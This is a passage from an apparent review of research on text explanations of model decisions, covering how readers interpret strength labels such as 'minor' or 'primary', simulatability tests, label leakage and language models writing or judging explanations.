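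In a linear model, changing a feature by a fixed amount always has the same effect, so one more late payment adds 0.10 to the risk rating for every applicant, whether late payments are labelled primary or trivial. For labels that describe a contribution compared with the average, the matching test would replace the feature with its average value. In a linear model with independent features, however, the resulting change equals the SHAP score, so the test would largely check the arithmetic. The fixed change is the better test of a phrase like "trivially affected by", which sounds like a claim about sensitivity.

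Changing one feature at a time misses the influence of features that can substitute for each other. If a person is unemployed and has an overdraft, and either is enough for a flag, changing only one leaves the flag in place. The label "primary" would then look wrong for both features. Changing all the "primary" features together would show that they do matter.

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that had run this test on the strength labels in template text, though one may exist elsewhere. Several studies test groups of features, but not the words that describe them. *Shapley in Context* (2026) compares the effect of removing the most important features with that of removing the least important. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) masks features with high, middle or low scores in models that make predictions about patients. *F-Fidelity* (2024) proves that a removal test can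 recover the sizes of "influence tiers", groups of inputs with equal influence, under idealised conditions and with a correct ranking. Designers could use such tiers to decide where one label should end and the next begin.

The closest study, *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), tested language models that explained their own decisions. In one task, eight models matched clients with financial advisers and listed the three client features that had influenced them most. The researchers then changed each feature and measured how often the decision changed. In a comparison using two of the models, features listed higher had a larger effect on average. Drastic changes to the first feature altered the decision 61.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the second and 32.2% for the third.

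Individual lists were much less reliable. For the adviser task, the correlation between a feature's place in the list and its measured effect averaged only 0.35 across the eight models. In 57.6% of responses, the model left out a feature that mattered more than at least one it listed.

The size of the change also mattered. In a second task, models rated how risky a prompt was, and replacing a risky passage with a similar one of the same kind changed the rating about equally often for all three places (31.1%, 33.1% and 30.7%). A test of strength labels should therefore try both small and large changes, because a label that fits a large drop in income may not fit a small one.

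## What do readers take the words to mean?

Readers often take a word of degree to mean something the writer did not intend, and they can still feel well informed. A strength label could therefore pass every test against the model and still mislead readers. Most of the evidence comes from research on coloured highlights, climate reports and expert testimony in court, and only a little comes from template text.

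### How people read the loan text

Forrest and colleagues tested their text about the refused applicant on 39 people they found through social media. Sixteen saw the table of nine scores and 23 saw the text; a software error made the groups uneven. Both groups answered the same seven questions.

| Question | Table group | Text group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.96 | 0.399 |
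| Own understanding of the decision (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 | 0.043 |
| Trust in a decision explained this way (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.35 | 0.471 |
| Naming the most influential feature (share correct) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.622 |
| Naming the features that favoured credit (share correct) | 0.90 | 0.64 | below 0.0001 |
| Naming the features that favoured refusal (share correct) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.113 |
| "The decision was close" (1 to 5, where 1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.037 |

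The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect.

The text group reported a better understanding of the decision, but they were worse at naming the features that had counted in the applicant's favour. The text lists all four of these features, but it does so in the last sentence and describes them as "minor", so some readers may have thought they were not worth ticking. Only two of the five features that counted against the applicant were "minor", and the text group did better on those five. The results would look the same if people had simply paid less attention to the end of the paragraph. Forrest and colleagues also point out that answering one of these questions may have helped people with the next.

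The text group disagreed more strongly than the table group that the decision had been close, and disagreeing counted as the right answer. The text group could read that 81% of the influence pointed to refusal, while the table group had to add up the decimals. But the 81% does not show how close the decision was, so the text may have made its readers more confident in a conclusion that neither format supported.

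These results come from a single loan decision and an unusual group of readers. Of the 39 people, 31 were men, 35 had a university degree and 19 of those had at least a master's. People with less education might have struggled more with the table, which gave every score to at least 16 decimal places. But rounding the numbers might have made the table easier for everyone.

The very low p-value for the favourable features may also make the result look more certain than it is. A score of 0.90 can't be a share of 16 people, so Forrest and colleagues seem to have counted every tick separately, as if one person's ticks were independent of each other. They also criticise their own questions, because most of them ask readers to identify causes rather than reason about them. They suggest asking whether the applicant should challenge the decision.

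Other small studies have also found that people can feel better informed than they are. After 16 people had explored Chromik's charts and template sentences, 11 felt that they at least knew which features mattered more than others, but only six of those 11 predicted the model's output better than random guessing. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people preferred explanations in words to feature-importance maps and decision trees. They performed better with words than with the maps, but they made more consecutive mistakes with words than with the decision trees, which they liked least.

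### Words for probability

Psychologists have studied for decades how people understand words like "likely". Such words resemble strength labels like "slightly influenced", because both stand for a range of numbers that the reader may not see. The research is only an analogy, though, since "likely" describes an uncertain event and a strength label describes part of a model's calculation.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes definitions of the probability words its reports use. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

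Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested these words on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also look up the definitions. Two more groups saw a range of numbers next to each word, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one.

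A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. In the two groups without numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". For "very unlikely", that is more than three times the IPCC's upper limit. In these groups, 64% of people put at least some of the words in the wrong order.

Readers' estimates for the same word could be far apart, but each reader gave similar estimates for it in different sentences, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the differences. Age, sex and general attitudes to climate change did not explain them either. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", because people assume that everyone else understands the words as they do.

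Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people took the IPCC's probability words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If people read strength labels the same way, they would overestimate a "trivial" influence and underestimate a "primary" one. A template's labels may also convey a different strength when translated, since *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did.

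### Words for the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists use phrases that are closer to strength labels, such as "weak support" and "strong support". Each phrase stands for a range of the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the findings are under one hypothesis than under another. In a trial, one hypothesis might be that the defendant left a shoeprint, and the other that someone else did.

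Researchers can check how strongly people take such evidence by asking for the odds of guilt before and after they read it:

$$\text{effective ratio} = \frac{\text{odds after the evidence}}{\text{odds before the evidence}}$$

Suppose a juror starts at even odds of guilt and then hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If the evidence bears directly on guilt, the odds should rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. A juror who ends at 60% has treated the ratio as 1.5, and one who ends at 40% has treated it as 0.67, taking evidence against the defendant as evidence in the defendant's favour.

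This reversal is called the *weak evidence effect*. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, observed it in two experiments, in which 494 and 411 people read a summary of a theft trial. An expert gave the strength of the evidence as a number or in words. In the first experiment, a ratio of 4.5 corresponded to "weak or limited" support, 450 to "moderately strong" and 495,000 to "very strong". People who read about weak support for guilt tended to become less convinced that the defendant was guilty. The effect was clearest when the expert used words, and it appeared only for evidence against the defendant.

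Martire and colleagues think the effect depends on people's expectations. For example, jurors may expect a prosecution expert to have strong evidence and so take "weak" as a sign that the case is poor.

A later experiment by Martire and others compared four ways of presenting the evidence. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, report how many people showed the weak evidence effect with each:

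| Presentation | People showing the effect |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| Mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| Words, plus the full scale with its number ranges | 32% |
| Number alone | 13% |

A template could conceivably have a similar effect. An applicant who reads that a refusal was "weakly supported by the length of the loan" might conclude that the loan's length had helped. The forensic studies don't show that this happens with templates, because their readers were judging guilt, not a description of a model. Designers can still reduce the risk by stating the direction separately, as in "the length of the loan counted against you, but only slightly".

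Readers make the opposite mistake with strong words, taking them to mean less than intended. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that people almost always treat evidence as weaker than its stated value. A likelihood ratio of one million often had a median effective ratio below 10, and stating the ratio as a number did not fix this. In one experiment, people gave the same ratio more weight for DNA than for shoeprints, perhaps because they doubted that a shoeprint could be such good evidence. Similarly, an applicant might find "strongly influenced by income" more believable than "strongly influenced by the purpose of the loan", and so take "strongly" to mean less when it describes the loan's purpose.

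### Coloured words

The closest direct evidence comes from a study of explanations that colour each word of a text by its attribution score. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. The researchers assigned the attribution scores at random, so the colours were the only information about importance.

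The colours had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings gradually rose as people worked through the sentences. People rated emotionally charged words as more important than their colours implied, apparently because they would have relied on those words themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

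Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people and a different task, fact-checking. Word length and sentence length again affected people's ratings of the words. A word's position in the sentence also affected its rating, though it had not in English.

In the English study, people judged the colours relative to each other. A word of a given colour got a higher rating if it ranked higher within its sentence. One participant explained a rating of 3 by saying that the word seemed to be the third darkest. This effect did not appear in German, but it did in a third study, which used real attribution scores. Bar charts removed the effect of word length but not that of rank.

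The effect of rank could be a problem for labels meant to be comparable between cases. A designer might define "moderate" by a fixed cut-off, but an applicant could still read it as "most important" if every other feature in the text is labelled "weak".

Nearby words can also change how important a word seems. In Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 100 crowdworkers rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences; 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores. With random scores, a word seemed less important if an unrelated neighbour had a stronger colour. When the two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", and the rated word had a moderate score, the effect could reverse, so that a strongly coloured "New" made "York" seem more important.

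With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. They present their study only as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, so it is uncertain whether readers would see savings as less important in a sentence that also names a much larger influence.

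Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no direct tests of strength labels, but two searches are too few to conclude that none exist. Rossberg and colleagues prepared 40 template explanations for users to rate, but their template has no strength labels. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a study of 316 people that used credit applications, but it is about how conversation can correct readers who draw conclusions beyond an explanation's scope.

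Researchers could easily run a basic test by showing people the loan text and asking what percentage of the total influence they think a "minor" feature had, and the lowest and highest percentages the word could mean. They could then compare the answers with the real shares, which range from 0.7% to 8.6%.

### Numbers, published scales and fewer labels

Printing a number beside the word is the remedy with the best support. In the study by Budescu and colleagues, number ranges in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, which is still too high. Narrower ranges also led people to give narrower estimates, so readers were paying attention to the numbers.

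*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and both together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers worked better than words alone, whether or not words accompanied them. According to a preprint of the study, adding words to the numbers brought no advantage over numbers alone. If so, a strength label does not make the number clearer, and the reason to keep it is that people like words and find them natural.

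A number helps only if readers know what it measures, and an applicant could easily misread the loan text's "40% of the whole decision". *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested what people thought a feature's percentage meant in an explanation of a patient's cancer risk. The possible answers included the change in risk if the feature returned to its baseline value, the part of the risk associated with the feature, and the average risk for patients with the same value. All of these sound plausible, so a template should name the quantity, for example "40% of the total influence".

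Numbers also make it harder to choose words for effect. In two experiments, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*) found that people use words strategically when they want to persuade. One experiment was about probabilities, and in the other, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. A company that wanted to play down a feature could set the cut-off for "minor" high enough to include it, but if the feature's share were also printed, readers would see how much the word covered.

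Publishing the scale is less effective. When Budescu and colleagues let readers look up the IPCC's definitions, the share of people whose range for a word fell entirely within the official one rose only from 6% to 14%, averaged over the four main words. Most readers of a loan decision would probably make less effort than paid volunteers. The forensic results are more encouraging, since showing the full scale next to the words halved the weak evidence effect. A template could show its scale by printing the cut-offs under the text. This works for labels based on a feature's share of the total, but a rule that always calls the largest score "primary" has no cut-offs to print.

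Designers could also fit the scale to the way people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They took the meanings Americans gave to four probability words in daily life and calculated the cut-offs that would produce the most agreement. Budescu reports that answers from Australian and British readers matched the new scale about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. More than half the answers still didn't match, so designers would need to print numbers even with better cut-offs.

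The case for using fewer labels is more speculative. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort likelihood ratios into only two levels, with a boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. In one experiment they review, people's beliefs were about the same after ratios of 5 and 55, and about the same after 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Most of the other experiments tested only two values, so they can't show whether people distinguish more than two levels. If strength labels work similarly, readers would gain little from a scale with five or six steps, and each extra step would be another chance to put the words in the wrong order.

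Budescu and colleagues recommend using phrases that share a word, such as "likely" and "very likely", to make their order clearer. For features, this would mean "weak influence" and "strong influence" instead of a mixture such as "primarily", "important" and "minor". But with only a few labels, very different scores get the same one, as housing and the purpose of the loan do in the loan text. Printing the shares would reduce this problem.

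## Do these explanations help people predict the model?

Template text may help people predict a model, but the evidence is weak. Feldhus and colleagues had people guess a classifier's output, but every participant saw some kind of explanation, so we don't know how well they would have guessed without one. In a later study that used a language model as the reader, one template helped it a lot and another didn't help at all, but the helpful one may have worked mainly by supplying useful text.

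### Guessing the output as a test

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output. It can be measured for any kind of explanation, so researchers use it to compare kinds that are hard to compare directly, such as heatmaps and sentences. They give each to readers and count the correct predictions. The result depends on every step between the model and the reader, so inaccurate feature scores, misleading words and careless reading can all lower it.

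In *forward simulation*, the reader sees an input with its explanation and guesses the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader also sees the output and guesses what the model would do with a different input. Refused applicants already know the decision, so the counterfactual version is closer to what they need.

Readers can often guess correctly without an explanation. Most people would expect a lender's model to refuse someone with no savings and an overdrawn account. A fair test therefore measures the gain over readers who saw no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

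$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If readers guess 80% of outputs correctly without an explanation and 85% with one, the gain is 5 percentage points and the normalised gain is 25%.

In counterfactual simulation, the result depends on which inputs the tester chooses. For example, a text that wrongly makes late payments sound harmless will mislead readers about the effect of another late payment, but the tester will find this error only by changing the number of late payments. If the tester changed the loan length instead, the same text would look helpful.

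Mayne and colleagues describe other ways to choose new cases badly. If each case changes only one feature, the test misses interactions between features. Random edits can produce cases that make no sense. If a new case is too different from the original, the reader needs knowledge that the explanation was never meant to provide. Their own test used real records that differed from the original in at most two features.

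### Ten readers and four kinds of explanation

Feldhus and colleagues asked ten people to guess how BERT, an older language model, had classified texts. The texts were 80 film reviews, which BERT sorted into positive and negative, and 120 news items, which it sorted into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The participants had a background in computational linguistics but little or no experience with explanation methods. For each guess, they saw the text and one explanation, which they then rated from 1 to 7 for helpfulness and ease of understanding.

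The explanations came in four formats. The first was a heatmap that coloured each word by its attribution score. The second, used only for the film reviews, showed the passages that a separate model selected as most relevant. The third was template text. The fourth was a brief explanation written by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, which was given the predicted label and every word with its score.

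The template program finds high-scoring phrases by sliding a window along the text and averaging the scores of the words inside. A second search also includes words that are close together but not adjacent.

The program takes up to five candidates from each search and adds the five highest-scoring single words. It joins neighbouring candidates into longer phrases, then keeps the ones with the largest share of the total attribution. Finally, it inserts them into a sentence such as "The words … and … are most important."

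| Format | Reviews: correct guesses | Reviews: correct when BERT was wrong | Reviews: ease | News: correct guesses | News: correct when BERT was wrong | News: ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.75% | 74.49% | 4.35 | 79.83% | 70.17% | 5.02 |
| Extracted passages | 85.94% | 58.43% | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| Template | 87.50% | 63.90% | 4.67 | 79.50% | 69.37% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.06% | 84.65% | 5.88 | 77.60% | 64.53% | 5.77 |

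A guess counted as correct if it matched BERT's label, even when BERT was wrong. Feldhus and colleagues deliberately included many of BERT's mistakes, which made up 25% of the reviews and 46.67% of the news items. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true label would have scored 75% on the reviews and 53% on the news. People who read templates scored higher, with 87.5% and 79.5%, which suggests that they learned something about the model from the templates. But a confusing text might mislead people and BERT in the same way, and measuring how often that happened would require a group that saw no explanations.

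BERT's mistakes also account for nearly all of the difference between formats. The totals imply that participants guessed about 95% to 97% of BERT's correct predictions on film reviews, whichever format they saw, but 58% to 85% of its wrong ones. Readers need an explanation most when BERT is wrong, because their own judgement of the text would lead them to guess its prediction incorrectly. In these cases, templates did about ten points worse than heatmaps on film reviews and slightly worse on news.

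Feldhus and colleagues report that both the templates and the GPT-3.5 texts were generally easier to understand than heatmaps. The ratings support this for GPT-3.5 on both datasets, but for templates only on film reviews, where templates scored 4.67 and heatmaps 4.35. On news, heatmaps scored slightly higher than templates, at 5.02 to 4.90. Participants also found heatmaps more helpful than templates on both datasets.

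The study is also limited because each person saw 340 explanations of at most 200 texts, so they must have seen some texts more than once and could have remembered an earlier guess. High ratings did not guarantee understanding. Even when participants had guessed wrong, they rated GPT-3.5's explanations of news items 5.10 out of 7 for ease on average.

### What GPT-3.5 got wrong

GPT-3.5 was the most popular format, but it sometimes misreported the scores and even the words. In one film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", which reversed the meaning. It also corrected small typing errors and replaced "not reliable" with "unreliable", which matters only if the reader wants to find the exact words. In a business news item, it presented "group" and "growth" as important, although their scores were among the lowest. On film reviews, it interpreted negative scores correctly in only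 72.5% of cases, apparently because it confused a negative score with negative sentiment.

These errors make its 94% accuracy on film reviews surprising. One possible reason for the high accuracy is that GPT-3.5 sometimes questioned BERT's predictions. It did this for 11 of the 20 reviews that BERT had misclassified and for none of the others. Reviews have only two possible labels, so a reader who thinks a review is negative and sees the prediction questioned can work out that BERT chose "positive". With four news topics, the same doubt rules out one topic and leaves three. GPT-3.5 also questioned the predictions for only 13 of the 56 misclassified news items. These differences could help explain why GPT-3.5 came first on reviews and last on news, though Feldhus and colleagues didn't test this.

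### A language model as the reader

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using a language model in place of human readers. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, and some questions have no answer in it. Three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered both questions.

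Another model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to the second question, first given only the answer to the first question, and then given an explanation of that answer too. Hong and Roth measured how much the explanation increased the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

The templates use scores from MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of a passage and records how the model's output changes. It scores whole sentences first, then the words in the highest-scoring sentence. The sentence template is "The model mainly relies on the following sentences: … and …" and the word template is "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are … and …". A hybrid template uses the sentence version and adds, "Within this evidence, the most important tokens are … and …". In the main test, the sentence template named only the top sentence, the word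 template named only the top word, and the hybrid named one of each.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the top sentence and word as a more fluent explanation. They asked the three models to explain their own answers, either by justifying them afterwards or by reasoning step by step before answering.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
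| Hybrid template | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Word template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The figures are gains in percentage points. For Llama, the sentence template corrected 265 predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong, while the word template corrected 58 and made 62 wrong.

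An example shows why single words help so little. Asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the model answers "Arthur Woolf". The word template gives "Arthur" as the most important token, which adds almost nothing to the answer. The sentence template quotes the full sentence, which also mentions that Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804.

Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. The rewrite's poor result fits this, because rewriting can remove information. In the Woolf example, the rewrite keeps the patent but drops the invention of 1804. The hybrid template's result is harder to explain. It adds one word to the sentence from the sentence template, yet it gave a smaller gain for all three models. An extra word can't remove information, so the way the explanation presented the information must have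 affected GPT-5-mini's response.

### Information about the model or help with the question?

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the model. For example, if the second question about Woolf asks when he invented his method for reducing heating and cooling, a reader who has seen the quoted sentence can answer "1804". A competent model will probably give the same answer, so the reader can predict it correctly after learning only about Woolf.

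This problem may have affected the whole study. Hong and Roth say the predictor sees the original input, which includes the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the model's first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. If GPT-5-mini didn't have the passage, a sentence quoted in an explanation gave it part of the text that the other models were reading. One of their examples also suggests that the passage was missing. When GPT-5-mini was asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded and was shown no explanation, it predicted 1890. Judging by the model's reasoning, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263.

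As a check on Llama, Hong and Roth replaced the top sentence with a random one. Random sentences raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence, so about a quarter of the gain could come from having any sentence at all. The rest depended on choosing the right sentence.

Even those 12.5 points may not reflect information about Llama. The top sentence will often contain the answer to the first question, and question writers may return to the sentences with the most facts, so the top sentence could help with a second question whichever model was answering. A stricter check would be to quote a sentence that a person, or an attribution method applied to another model, had picked as important for the first question.

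Hong and Roth ran a check of that kind on step-by-step reasoning but not on templates. They gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answer:

| Model to predict | Its own reasoning | Reasoning from the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +19.0 (Mistral), +22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | +18.4 | +16.3 (Llama), +17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen | +22.3 | +20.1 (Llama), +21.8 (Mistral) |

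Using another model's reasoning preserved 79% to 98% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information useful for predicting any of the three models. Each model's own reasoning was still the best guide to its answers, but only by 0.4 to 5 points.

Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern with stronger models and tasks closer to lending, such as predicting a person's income from census records. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%, and for the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Much of an explanation's value seems to come from giving a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model can also give.

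Another experiment by Hong and Roth removed the advantage of seeing extra text. They trained a small "student" model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in its training data. At test time, the student saw the passage and the question but no explanation. Training on template explanations changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. This would fit with the sentence template having helped mainly by quoting the passage, though the student may instead have been bad at learning from such text. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised the student's accuracy by 15.3 points when it imitated Llama and 3.3 when it imitated Mistral.

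### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation, an explanation can reveal the output, which researchers call *label leakage*. A text that begins "Your application was refused because" makes the output trivial to guess. The loan text by Forrest and colleagues would leak even without the word "refused", because it also states that 81% of the influence pointed away from credit. Any template that gives the direction of each influence will leak in this way. Applicants need to know the direction, so leakage is a problem more for the test than for the explanation.

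Feldhus and colleagues removed the predicted label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's texts. For the business topic, for example, they also replaced "finance" and "the economy". Other wording can still reveal the label, such as a remark that the reviewer "enjoyed these aspects of the movie". About half of the texts on film reviews linked words to associations such as positive emotions, and a tenth summarised the review or the decision. Some of GPT-3.5's lead on film reviews could therefore come from wording that reveals the label.

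Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate leakage from other help. They first check whether a reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the input. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and take the plain average:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

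Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Among these 80, correct guesses rise from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 percentage points. Among the other 20, they fall from 12 to 11, a loss of 5 points. The overall gain is 19 points, but the adjusted score is 10 because it averages the two groups' changes with equal weight.

Adjusting for leakage can change how explanations rank. On common-sense questions, predictions were 92.3% correct with one model's explanations and 90.1% correct with explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3. Hase and colleagues found that crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer. People may prefer an explanation partly because it makes the answer obvious.

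*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that frequent leakage can make the averaging in the adjusted score unreliable. On one of the datasets that Hase and colleagues used, about 97% of human explanations leaked, so half of the score depended on the remaining 3%.

Counterfactual simulation avoids the simplest kind of leakage because the reader already knows the first output. But the explanation can still reveal the answer to the second question. In the example about the Office of Eastern Medicine, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention that office. GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but it needed little understanding of the model to do so.

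### Can a model stand in for people?

Language models can make thousands of guesses cheaply, and many researchers now use them in place of human readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies this by citing a positive correlation between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. Direct comparisons between people and models give less support for the substitution.

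Feldhus and colleagues trained T5, another language model, to guess BERT's label from the explanation alone. On film reviews, T5 was right 94.3% of the time with templates and 81.3% with GPT-3.5's texts, whereas people had done better with GPT-3.5's texts. People had also seen the review itself, but adding the review barely changed T5's accuracy (94.9% with templates and 81.3% with GPT-3.5's texts). A researcher who used T5 to choose a format would have picked the one that worked less well for people. T5 could learn from training examples how each kind of text relates to BERT's labels, while people had only a short tutorial.

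Hong and Roth compared people and models in an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), using explanations that language models gave for their own yes-or-no answers. When 28 people saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy at predicting its answers to related questions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy of the two models that served as judges rose by about 15 and 31 points on average, though on a larger set of questions and explanations. On the questions people answered, a model judge's guess matched a person's only about 60% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guesses.

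Results can also depend on which model is the judge. When Hong and Roth repeated their template test for Llama with DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini as the judge, the gain from the sentence template fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points. The hybrid template also gave a gain of 3.9 points, so its earlier disadvantage seems specific to GPT-5-mini. Step-by-step reasoning still gave the largest gain, at 17.9 points.

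In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models used as judges often solve the classification task themselves and make little use of the explanations. They tested how well four such judges predicted classifiers' labels. Half of the classifiers' predictions were wrong, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 50%. On film reviews, the judges' guesses matched the true labels far more often than they matched the classifier's, even when the judges had seen explanations. Attribution scores for example texts significantly improved the predictions of only one of the four judges and made another's significantly worse.

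One remedy is to hide the label names, so that the judge has to learn what "Class 1" means from the examples and explanations, but Poché and colleagues show that this can reward explanations for revealing the hidden names. They added a useless explanation that only told the judge which real label each hidden one stood for, and it beat every serious method of the same type. They recommend including such a baseline, testing several judges, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge and on which the model makes many errors. Their judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

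For a lender's template, a small test with people would be more informative than a large test with a single model as the judge. Each participant could read about a refused applicant and guess what the lender's model would decide after one or two realistic changes to the application. One group would see no explanation, another the real text, and a third the same text with the feature names shuffled. If participants predicted better with the real text than with the shuffled text, the gain would have to come from which features the text named.

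A fourth group could see the real text with "primarily" and "trivially" swapped. If this group guessed as well as the second, the strength labels would not be helping people predict the model. Neither Feldhus and colleagues nor Hong and Roth varied the strength of the wording, so their results can't show whether readers use it to make predictions.

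## What changes when a language model writes the text?

Readers tend to prefer a language model's text to a template's, but someone now has to check every explanation against the scores. A template program that reports one negative score correctly will report the next one correctly too, while a language model may reverse the direction of an influence in one text and get it right in the next. The best models now seldom make this mistake, but the usual checks don't cover whether words such as "slightly" or "decisive" fit the scores.

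### From fixed sentences to free prose

One early approach was to train a language model on explanations written by experts. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, showed eight computer scientists charts of attribution scores and asked them to summarise each chart in writing. They collected 700 summaries and kept the 469 that passed a manual check. The other third were inaccurate or incomplete. They used the resulting dataset, TEXEN, to train BART and T5, two language models that are small by today's standards.

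Before training, a program replaced the feature names with codes such as F4 and F6, in random order. The model therefore had to learn from the scores and couldn't rely on what it knew about wine or salaries. Once the model had written a text, the program put the real names back.

The codes made it harder to invent a feature, but the model could still put the wrong code in a sentence. Burton and colleagues checked 30 texts from each of eight versions of BART, and even the best version made errors in 25% of its sentences. It made errors in 14% of sentences about the most influential features, but in 53% of those that generalised about groups such as "all the remaining features". Another version wrote that all the remaining features counted against a prediction that an employee would leave, although several supported it.

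By 2023, researchers could prompt an existing language model instead of training their own. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) describes XAIstories, which gives GPT-4 a description of the data, a short account of SHAP and a table of scores. The prompt asks for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made its prediction. Over 90% of the lay readers surveyed found the narratives convincing. In a credit example, lay readers also answered comprehension questions correctly more often with a narrative than with a SHAP chart. However, the surveys did not test template-based explanations, and a convincing narrative can still be wrong.

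Explingo, which Zytek and others introduced in 2024, added a second language model to grade the narratives the first one writes. Cedro and Martens list the grading criteria as accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

Cedro and Martens argue that a good explanation needs the structure of a story, with causes and effects. They rewrite the template text that began with a loan amount of 3,632 euros but didn't mention that the amount had counted against the applicant. In their narrative, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", which pushes it towards bad risk, and the applicant's age then pulls it back. This version makes the direction of each effect clear, but it invents the sequence, because SHAP averages over every possible order of the features.

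### Checking rank, sign and value

In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens proposed a way to check narratives, which later researchers have adapted. A language model is given the narrative but not the scores, and fills in a table with each feature's rank by importance, the direction of its influence, and the applicant's value. Ordinary code then compares this table with the real one. The accuracy for each kind of entry is the share that match.

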